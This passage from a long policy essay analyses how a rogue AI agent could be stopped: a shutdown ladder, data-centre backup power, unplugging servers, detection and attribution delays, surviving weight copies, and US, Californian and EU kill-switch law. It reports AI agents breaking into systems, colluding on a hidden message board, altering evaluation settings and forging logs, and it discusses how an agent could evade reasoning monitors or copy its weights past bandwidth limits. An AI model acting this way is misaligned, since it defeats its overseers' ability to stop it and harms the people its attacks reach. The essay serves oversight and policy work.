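| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent holds credentials that nobody knows about |
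| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force other companies to disconnect the site from the internet | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the site's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
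| 6 | Cut off grid electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The ladder is meant for loss of control. Colgan and colleagues take their definition from RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman, Wu and colleagues, 2025): people fail to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Misuse and ordinary breakdowns are different because officials can order an owner to act.

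Steps 2 and 5 both cut network connections, but step 5 requires many more people to act. If six companies each own one of a site's outside connections, and each independently has a 90% chance of acting within an hour, the chance that all six do so is 53%. The data centre's staff could unplug the same six cables where they enter the building.

Officials would need step 6 only if the earlier steps had failed. That could happen if the developer refuses to act or can't, if the AI is using the company's credentials and monitoring against it, or if nobody can agree in time that the system is out of control. Falsified logs could make the first four steps fail together, so all four could fail more often than the once in 10,000 cases expected if each failed 10% of the time independently.

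The steps are ordered by how much disruption they cause, but responders don't have to try them one at a time. An operator that sees an agent attacking a hospital can unplug the servers running the agent while the developer is still looking for the agent's credentials.

### Why the chips keep running after a grid cut

Engineers design data centres to keep running through a power failure. Batteries or a spinning flywheel take over immediately and last long enough for diesel generators to start. The generators can then supply the building until they run out of fuel.

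NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that a fault on a high-voltage line caused six brief voltage drops in 82 seconds on the evening of 10 July 2024. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched to their own backup power. Many had controls that disconnect them from the grid after three voltage drops in a minute and keep them off until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand didn't return to the grid for hours.

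A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, a mechanical failure took a line in Northern Virginia out of service, and data centres using about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup generation. It was the largest such event in PJM's history. An earlier one, on 17 February 2025, involved about 1,500 megawatts.

In July 2024 the data centres switched automatically from the grid to their backup systems to protect their computers; the utility's equipment disconnected none of them. A deliberate cut by the utility would set off the same systems. These events are therefore good evidence that a grid cut would not stop a typical data centre at once, though they don't show how long its fuel would last.

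With 48 hours of backup fuel, the 100,000-chip cluster from the licensing examples could perform another 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice what a one-day licence would allow after a refusal. Some training sites may have less backup power, because a developer can restart an interrupted run from a saved copy. Others generate their own electricity, so cutting the grid connection might hardly affect them.

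To stop the chips, someone has to cut the power between the backup system and the servers. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off control, intended for fires, that does this. But the people who can reach it usually work for the data centre, so responders have to return to step 4.

A sudden cut can also disturb the grid. In July 2026, after the first 2,970 megawatts of demand disappeared, the voltage rose and a second group of data centres disconnected. PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. A 25-megawatt site would be only about 0.03% of the demand PJM was still serving, so caution is needed mainly with the largest sites.

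### What US law allows

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's electricity quickly enough. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules don't anticipate an urgent need to disconnect an industrial customer. Lawmakers also didn't write those rules for a building whose computers could act on their own and harm people thousands of miles away.

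The Brown researchers identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the hardware, backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. If the companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go through the courts, with cutting grid power as a weak fallback. Heatmap adds that the process could take long enough for an agent to copy itself elsewhere.

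This finding matters less in the most extreme emergencies, when officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles, and it doesn't apply to an operator willing to switch off its own machines. The gap is widest for a serious but limited incident in which a company disputes the evidence or fears that its customers will sue.

Contracts could close some of that gap without a new law. A data centre's lease could let the operator disconnect a tenant immediately after a specified type of warning, and protect the operator from claims if it acted in good faith. The best time to agree on these terms is before the tenant moves in. PJM's David Souder makes the same point about large electricity users, saying PJM wants new technical standards in place before they connect.

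Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. Even with a legal shutdown order, anyone cutting a data centre's power would still have to deal with its backup generators.

### Unplugging particular servers

An operator can often stop an agent without shutting down the building. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples fits on two servers with eight H100s each, which together draw about 20 kilowatts. In a 60-megawatt colocation data centre, where many companies rent space, shutting down the whole site would cut 3,000 times as much power as necessary, and some of the equipment switched off might belong to a hospital or an emergency service.

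Unplugging servers is also faster, because a technician can do it without involving a utility or a court. The technician has to disconnect the servers from any nearby batteries too. Some data centres have a large battery system for every few megawatts of equipment, but others put small batteries in the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers.

The technician could unplug the network cables first, which would isolate the agent without erasing the servers' working memory, as cutting the power would. Investigators might find evidence in that memory of where the agent had sent copies. But an isolated agent is still running, and servers often have a separate network connection for maintenance that a hurried technician could miss. If the agent is dangerous enough, stopping it should come before preserving the evidence.

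The operator has to know which servers to unplug. Cloud software moves jobs between machines, and the operator normally looks up where a job is running in a database, which an agent with enough access could alter. The operator could keep a second record on a computer that isn't connected to that database. If nobody can find the right servers in time, the sensible fallback is to cut off one room, then the whole building.

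Feldgoise and colleagues accept that a bigger incident may justify a broader and more disruptive stop. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. It could make this broad cut without cutting power, and customers could still use its models.

### How long a stop takes

The best-documented case is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis. The agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

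OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. The actions against Hugging Face had therefore probably ended before OpenAI knew there was anything to stop.

The Decoder says the agents were trying to steal test solutions. METR investigated the incident in August and thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI may have taken so long to suspect the agents partly because it believed they were isolated.

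A much smaller incident took longer to come to light. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) that the police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little damage, but the delay suggests that a single harmful action is harder to notice than thousands of them.

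The table divides a stop into six stages and shows what these and other events in 2026 reveal about each one.

| Stage | What has to happen | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices the activity | Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false tip |
| Attribute | Someone identifies the system and its operator | OpenAI needed at least a week from the first problematic behaviour |
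| Decide | Someone with authority chooses how to stop it | OpenAI now gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm |
| Deliver the order | The order reaches someone who can carry it out | Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before OpenAI knew its models were involved |
| Execute | That person cuts access or power | Virginia data centres switched to backup power when they left the grid |
| Verify | Someone checks that nothing is still running | The agents had compromised credentials on four more platforms |

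Most of the documented delay comes before anyone makes a decision. If detection and attribution take a week, cutting the decision time from 30 minutes to one minute shortens the whole response by only 0.3%. The 30-minute rule is much more useful once an alarm has sounded. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about 150 actions in 30 minutes.

OpenAI has changed its monitoring since July. According to Axios, the company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been early enough for a 30-minute response to prevent it. But OpenAI made this claim about an incident it had already studied, and the next one may look different. The monitor also reads the agents' written reasoning, so an agent that left its plans out of that reasoning would be harder to catch.

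OpenAI's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown would remove the half-hour wait, but every false alarm would interrupt real work, and the monitor would become a more attractive target. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by September.

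Developers could speed up attribution fairly cheaply. Each could keep a searchable record of its agents' outgoing connections and staff an emergency contact around the clock. A victim could then send the time and source of an attack to every large developer and ask whether they match its records. This wouldn't always work, because when an agent attacks through another company's computer, the attack appears to come from that company. It would have been worth trying in July, when the victim knew about the attack before the developer did.

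The final check also needs information that the agent can't alter. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account that on 19 July five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers and changed evaluation settings. A dashboard on those computers that showed every agent as stopped would have been weak evidence that they had stopped. Network records from an outside carrier, or a technician's report that the servers have no power, would be more reliable.

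### Why one surviving copy is enough

A model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. Training the 400-billion-parameter model took 16,000 H100s for 65 days, because the developer had to process 15 trillion tokens in a reasonable time. Running it means fitting 800 gigabytes of weights into memory. Each H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so ten chips are just enough for the weights, and 16 leave room for the model's working data.

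Computing power is even less of an obstacle, because writing 50 tokens a second takes about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a tenth of what one H100 can usefully do. The 16 chips would use about 20 kilowatts, compared with 20 megawatts for the training cluster, which is too little to pick out on a large building's electricity meter. Renting them would cost about $1,300 a day at the median price of August 2026.

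Copying is quick too. In the week OpenAI took to trace the July attack, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could have transferred the file 945 times. If an agent sends its weights to another site before the first one loses power, the shutdown leaves the second copy running.

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, people copy them before any incident occurs. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and anyone who downloaded them can run the model without asking Meta. Cutting power or network access to a site that uses an open model for an attack can stop that attack, but copies elsewhere will still work, and the developer has no list of them and no way to switch them off.

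Finding nearly all the copies may not be enough. If investigators have an independent 95% chance of finding each copy, they have a 36% chance of finding all of 20 copies and a 0.6% chance of finding all of 100. Removing most of them would still limit the damage if each copy could do only a fixed amount of harm, but it might only delay an agent that can replace lost copies.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for switching off a rogue AI system. In the optimistic one, the system has reached only a few data centres that are easy to find, and switching it off is fairly straightforward. In the pessimistic one, many copies run on personal computers or on a network of hijacked machines, and tracing them could be effectively impossible.

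Barnett and colleagues suggest making it harder for an agent to spread in the first place. Cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms could verify that their customers are real people or legitimate companies. That would make it harder for an agent to earn money and rent chips, though it wouldn't stop one that used a real person's stolen account. They also suggest finding and fixing security flaws before an agent can use them, and running public campaigns urging people not to help rogue systems.

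Another approach is to keep the weights in one place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model, because inspectors would have to know about all the chips running it. It suggests using strong security to stop the weights from leaving a data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely.

Limiting outgoing data to 1 megabit per second, as proposed for preventing large training runs, would also help here, because copying the weights would take 74 days instead of 11 minutes. That is longer than even the two-month delay over the false police tip. But an agent could get around the limit by using another connection or persuading someone to carry out a disk. The approach also conflicts with how companies sell AI, since they often keep copies in many data centres to serve customers around the world.

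### When a physical cut-off would still help

Cutting power or network access is most useful against a large training run, which needs thousands of chips with fast links between them. If a developer carries on after reviewers refuse the next instalment of compute, and its cluster is cut off, it could take a saved copy elsewhere but would need another cluster that size to continue at the same speed. The operator also has time to stop the run in an orderly way.

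The other good case is a moderately dangerous agent on identifiable hardware. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs and creates new credentials for itself. The developer can't intervene because the licence gives it no control over the adapted model or the servers.

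If an AI agent were launching attacks from a firm's servers, the data centre operator could stop them by unplugging the servers, provided the agent had no copy elsewhere. The victims would still have to cancel every credential the agent had created. The plan's main weakness is that the agent could use its income to run elsewhere, since even a few thousand dollars would pay for several days on rented chips. The operator should therefore cut the network before the agent learns it has been noticed. Meanwhile, cloud providers could look for new customers linked to the agent's accounts.

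Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. Cutting power or network access is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and order the cutoff. A very large model would be harder to spread. With 10 trillion parameters at two bytes each, it would take up 20 terabytes and need more than four hours to copy at 10 gigabits per second. Running it would require at least 250 H100s, so it could run in far fewer places than a smaller model. However, developers can shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, and a smaller model may be enough to cause harm.

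Once a dangerous system has spread around the world, the remaining options are drastic. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics over a wide area, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. The first two would also disrupt hospitals, payments and the communications that responders need. Barnett and colleagues also consider switching off parts of the electrical grid, but are unsure whether any such measure could stop a system running on personal computers.

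Protecting the likely targets may then achieve more than searching for copies. Barnett and colleagues recommend circuit breakers for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a failure in one part doesn't spread to the rest. The circuit breakers would limit the damage even if nobody could find the system that caused it.

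## Who may refuse a run or order a shutdown

In the United States, the right to order a shutdown nearly always belongs to the developer. No federal law requires a company to get outside permission before it trains a frontier model, and Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that would let an official shut one down.

### Developers decide for now

Anthropic has used this freedom to slow down. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training.) Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment,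 it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

The six-week delay would probably postpone dangerous capabilities very little. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates a median postponement of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could easily be far off. A small effect is plausible, though, because competitors keep training and Anthropic's own researchers keep working. A company that pauses alone bears the whole burden and gets only a small part of the benefit, which is the main reason to want somebody who can stop every developer at once.

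Officials already have some informal influence. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of models before release, according to an August letter from five Democratic senators, who complained that the administration's standards were opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in June to a short list of government-approved partners, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* treats as part of a new system of government control over releases. The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. These measures concern releases and audits, and none gives an official a clear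 power to refuse a training run.

### The June order against Anthropic

The US government has come closest to ordering a shutdown with a Commerce Department letter of 12 June 2026, after which Anthropic withdrew its two newest models worldwide. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring the Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters (2026), which saw a copy.

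The letter relied on export control powers. Under the Export Administration Regulations, officials can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it confidentially that it now needs a licence for some transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited: a regulation on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

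Neither fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. The rules also restrict the "release" of technology, and a person who prompts Fable never sees its weights or source code. Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory might ask enough questions to train a copy on the replies. The essay responds that the department's own rules don't count potential access as a release. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

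Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) took a slightly more generous view in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Rozenshtein worried more about the decision itself, because the two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. No neutral party had to resolve the dispute before the order took effect.

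Anthropic pulled both models within hours of receiving the letter, which arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Lifting the order took longer. A second letter on 26 June let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 returned to the public on 30 June, after 18 days (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026).

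Export control is also poorly suited to serve as a kill switch. A company able to check its users' nationality, which Anthropic was not, could have kept serving every American, including criminals, and the letter would not have interrupted a training run. Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to write standards and a procedure.

### Two emergency powers before Congress

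Members of the House introduced two bills on 23 July that would do this. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The other is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose section 8 contains the emergency power. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored it with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor, has since published a revised FRONTIER Act, so the right-hand column below gives the terms as of July.

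| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (July text) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The Commerce Secretary, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" that has already happened | An "imminent catastrophic risk", even before any harm |
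| Can it stop training? | No | Yes |
| Can it stop internal use? | Possibly, if the company also sells access to models | Yes |
| How long an order lasts | No limit given | Up to 45 days at first, then up to 90 days at a time |
| Appeal | To the same Secretary within 48 hours, with an answer in five days; the order stays in force | A hearing before an officer whom the Secretary chooses; no court can halt the first order until a final one follows |
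| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order, and $2 million a day for having no working switch | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |
| Does anyone check that the system stopped? | Yes, the Secretary must audit or otherwise verify it | No such duty |

The triggers differ more than the table shows. Under the Kill Switch Act, a covered incident occurs when an AI system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its abilities or actions from monitors, escapes control, or through unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Incidents during red-teaming or other structured tests don't count. The FRONTIER Act has a higher threshold. It requires a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage,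 in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The bill excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) links the Kill Switch Act to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which is a useful test case for both powers. OpenAI's agents escaped control, but they were taking part in a structured evaluation at the time. The better reading is that an attack on another company's computers falls outside any evaluation, but a developer could still use this point to contest an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the conduct was of the right kind but the known damage was far too small, so the Secretary would have had to find that a catastrophe was impending. Quite possibly, neither power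 would have applied.

The Kill Switch Act couldn't enforce a reviewer's refusal either, since it doesn't apply to training. It covers only companies that offer models to others and earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. A well-funded laboratory with no product would be exempt, however dangerous its model. Section 8 could stop such a laboratory in the middle of a run. In the earlier example of 50,000 rented H100s, a 45-day order would cost about $183 million in idle chips, roughly half the cost of the whole run, unless the developer found other uses for them.

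Fines of this size deter small companies more than large ones. A $20 million daily penalty would ruin a firm at the $500 million threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its models. But a firm with $7.3 billion in annual revenue earns $20 million a day, so it could in principle defy the order and pay the fine out of revenue. The FRONTIER Act's prison terms are therefore more important than its fines.

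A sensible law would combine the Kill Switch Act's rules on preparation and checking with most of the FRONTIER Act's procedure. The Kill Switch Act requires companies to build a switch in advance and the Secretary to check that it worked, but it has no rule for ending a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act requires each order to state what the developer must fix and when the order will end. To pass the July versions of both bills, Congress would need a small amendment, because section 8 would be the only way to suspend a developer over imminent catastrophic risk unless another law expressly referred to that section. Neither bill covers copies of an open model that other people run.

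### Approving releases and limiting growth

Trahan's revision matters most for the states because it does not override stronger state laws. A draft that she and Obernolte published in June would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, because its sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Hashim and colleagues call the revision a remarkable shift. It has left the new bill without Obernolte's formal support, though Trahan is still talking to him.

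By early December Congress had three serious proposals, according to Hashim and colleagues. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and how early anyone can say no:

- **The revised FRONTIER Act** relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
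- **Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act** also uses such organisations but requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. The models would have to meet standards that the government sets.

As described, none of the three makes a developer wait for permission before starting a training run. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Compute is the most obvious input. If CAISI limited a developer's next model to three times the compute of its last one, the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model could use at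 most 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the request for 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example would fail.

A limit on capabilities would be much harder to apply, because the developer might not learn that it had broken the limit until after the run. The phrase "specify and adhere to" also leaves unclear how far companies would write their own limits. If they do, the rule's strictness will depend on CAISI's willingness to reject loose limits. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

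The draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the growth limits would not apply until the middle of 2028. Of the three, it is the only one with a Republican backer, and it has just one. Its three sponsors published the outline only on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

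A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further, banning artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and temporarily pausing the development of advanced AI. Under a rule like that, nobody has to judge individual requests, because Congress has already refused them all. This avoids reviewers' mistakes, but it also stops good runs along with bad ones.

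### California

California tried to require a kill switch two years before Congress took up the idea. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. It would also have had to describe when it would do so. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model would have had to be able to cut off the customer. The developer would still have decided whether to shut down its model, but the state attorney general could have sued afterwards.

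Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. In 2025 he signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but includes no shutdown requirement.

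The incidents of summer 2026 revived the idea. In September Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which lets the state certify independent organisations to check AI models. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, then gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The agency had to consider a kill switch for frontier models, with one of these organisations continually verifying that the switch works. It also had to consider stationing the organisations inside the laboratories and requiring developers to report more kinds of loss of control.

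The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four advisers, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political theorist Rob Reich. Later that year, on 8 December, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported that state lawmakers want to station independent auditors inside the companies building the most advanced models.

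Continuous checking improves on SB 1047, under which a developer could have claimed to have a switch even if it had never worked. But the checking won't start soon, because the state has until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for certifying the checkers. The order also calls for a switch and for somebody to test it, but doesn't specify who may use it.

### Europe

The European Commission already has a legal power that Congress is still debating, though it is narrower than a kill switch. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, or order the provider to withdraw or recall it from the EU market. A panel of scientists independent of both the industry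 and the Commission's staff can alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million, equal to 30 days of the Kill Switch Act's largest penalty.

These powers apply to the EU market, so a recall would not stop a training run in Texas or cut off a user in Brazil. The AI Act also largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale. The procedure is designed for a provider that argues its case over weeks, so it suits a model that turns out to be unsafe better than an agent that is already breaking into hospital networks.

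Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported in September that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch, arguing that Britain would still be at the mercy of systems created in the US. This is a good reason to doubt that a British switch would be enough, but a weaker reason not to have one, since a British data centre could be running a copy of a dangerous system.

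### Why a developer stops too late

The developer has the best information and can act fastest. OpenAI's staff have half an hour to check an alarm, and no outside body could read a warning, understand it and send an order in that time.

The trouble is what the developer has to lose. Suppose stopping a system costs C, and the system would otherwise do harm H with probability p. From the public's point of view, stopping is worthwhile when the expected harm is greater than the cost:

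p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

A developer that would bear only a share s of the harm benefits from stopping only when:

p > C ÷ (s × H)

If stopping a system costs $10 million and the harm would be $1 billion, the public would want it stopped once the risk passed 1%. A developer that expected to pay for a tenth of the harm would wait until the risk passed 10%.

Lawmakers can narrow this gap by making developers pay for more of the damage. If s were 1, the two thresholds would be the same. The SAFE AI Act would increase developers' share by holding them liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But a company can't pay more than it has. Even under full liability, a company worth $50 billion that caused a $1 trillion disaster would pay for at most 5% of the damage, so liability works worst for the disasters a kill switch is mainly meant for.

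Anthropic's delay shows that a company will sometimes accept a disadvantage that nobody imposed on it. But in June, shortly before the Commerce letter, Amodei also called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* discusses this proposal alongside the letter. According to Rozenshtein, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model if the tests found it unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

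In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says the draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in the autumn was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thinks the draft would arguably have made it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. Hashim favours strict regulation and may have read the draft uncharitably. Even so, a safety system should not depend on the company with the most to lose always deciding against its own interests. The law should give developers the first duty to stop, but it should also let others stop them.

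### The cloud provider

A cloud provider controls the machines, so it can shut down a model when the developer won't. It may also be the only one that can stop an open model that someone other than the developer is running on rented chips. Neither of the July bills covers that case, and SB 1047's duty on companies that rent out computing power would have covered only part of it.

Providers know much less than developers about what a model is doing, and they have conflicting interests. They lose revenue when they cut off a good customer, but they may also gain, because the largest providers build AI themselves or invest in it. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, and was reportedly the partner whose findings led to the June order. The conflict exists even if Amazon acted in good faith, because a provider with the power to disconnect a frontier developer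 could be its supplier, shareholder and competitor at once.

Compute providers should probably have the power to impose only a short hold. A provider that detected an attack coming from its servers could disconnect them for perhaps a day while it notified a regulator, which would then have to confirm the decision or let it lapse.

### A regulator or a court

Only a public authority can stop every developer, and voters can eventually hold it to account. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause argued that government, not companies, should set mandatory standards, and that independent audits should be compulsory (ARI, 2026). There is also public support for strict measures. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of US adults said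 AI development should be paused.

Regulators have their own bias toward ordering shutdowns, because an official gets the blame for a disaster that a shutdown would have prevented but suffers little for a false alarm. If the official in the earlier example counted only a tenth of the losses from stopping, the threshold for stopping would fall from 1% to 0.1%. Industry pressure might raise it again, but there's no reason to expect the two effects to balance.

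The choice of department matters too. Homeland Security would act through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which is used to responding to attacks. Commerce has CAISI, which tests models, but the department also exists to promote American business, which could make it slow to shut down a leading exporter. CAISI hasn't finished its security standards for AI agents, according to an opinion article in CyberScoop. Whichever department Congress picks will need staff who can act quickly. If an official took a day to decide, agents working at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack would take about 7,000 more actions.

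A judge is the most independent candidate, with the least reason to favour the company or the government. But a judge can't start a case, knows little about AI and needs time to hear both sides. This process can be slow. In the June episode, the lawsuit came 11 days after the order, and Fable 5 was back a week after that. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a developer might have had to wait up to 45 days before a court could stop an order.

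Federal judges already grant emergency orders without hearing the other side, and those orders normally expire after 14 days unless the judge extends them. Congress could treat shutdowns similarly, with an official's order taking effect at once and lapsing after two weeks unless a judge, with independent technical advice, found enough evidence to continue it. The Kill Switch Act and section 8 both fall far short of this standard. Under the Act, the Secretary hears appeals against the Secretary's own order, and under section 8, the Secretary chooses the hearing officer.

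### The Lawfare critique and the replies

Klaassen and Frazier argued on the legal site Lawfare in October that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

The bills answer the first question, since each names a single cabinet secretary, but the criticism holds for the other two. "Loss of control" can mean anything from an agent ignoring one instruction to a system spreading across the internet, and the Kill Switch Act's response could range from slowing one account to turning off a model that millions of people use. It's also unclear which companies the bill covers. A firm that builds somebody else's model into its own product would have to work out how much of its revenue comes "from such technology", and the bill doesn't explain how.

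Other critics oppose the idea itself. The CyberScoop article compares the Kill Switch Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US plan for encryption that the government could unlock, and argues that a compulsory switch would give attackers a new weakness to exploit. It prefers compulsory testing by friendly attackers, stronger security rules and clear liability. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. The risk of a hijacked switch is serious, but CyberScoop's alternatives mostly help before an incident, and none would stop an attack already under way. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) responds by citing the July incident, in which OpenAI's models roamed the internet for four days and did things that would be felonies if a person did them.

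Vague wording is easier to fix than a missing power. Congress could specify the narrowest stop that would end each type of incident, and let the Secretary use a broader one only after explaining in writing why the narrower one had failed or would fail.

### Several bodies, or several countries

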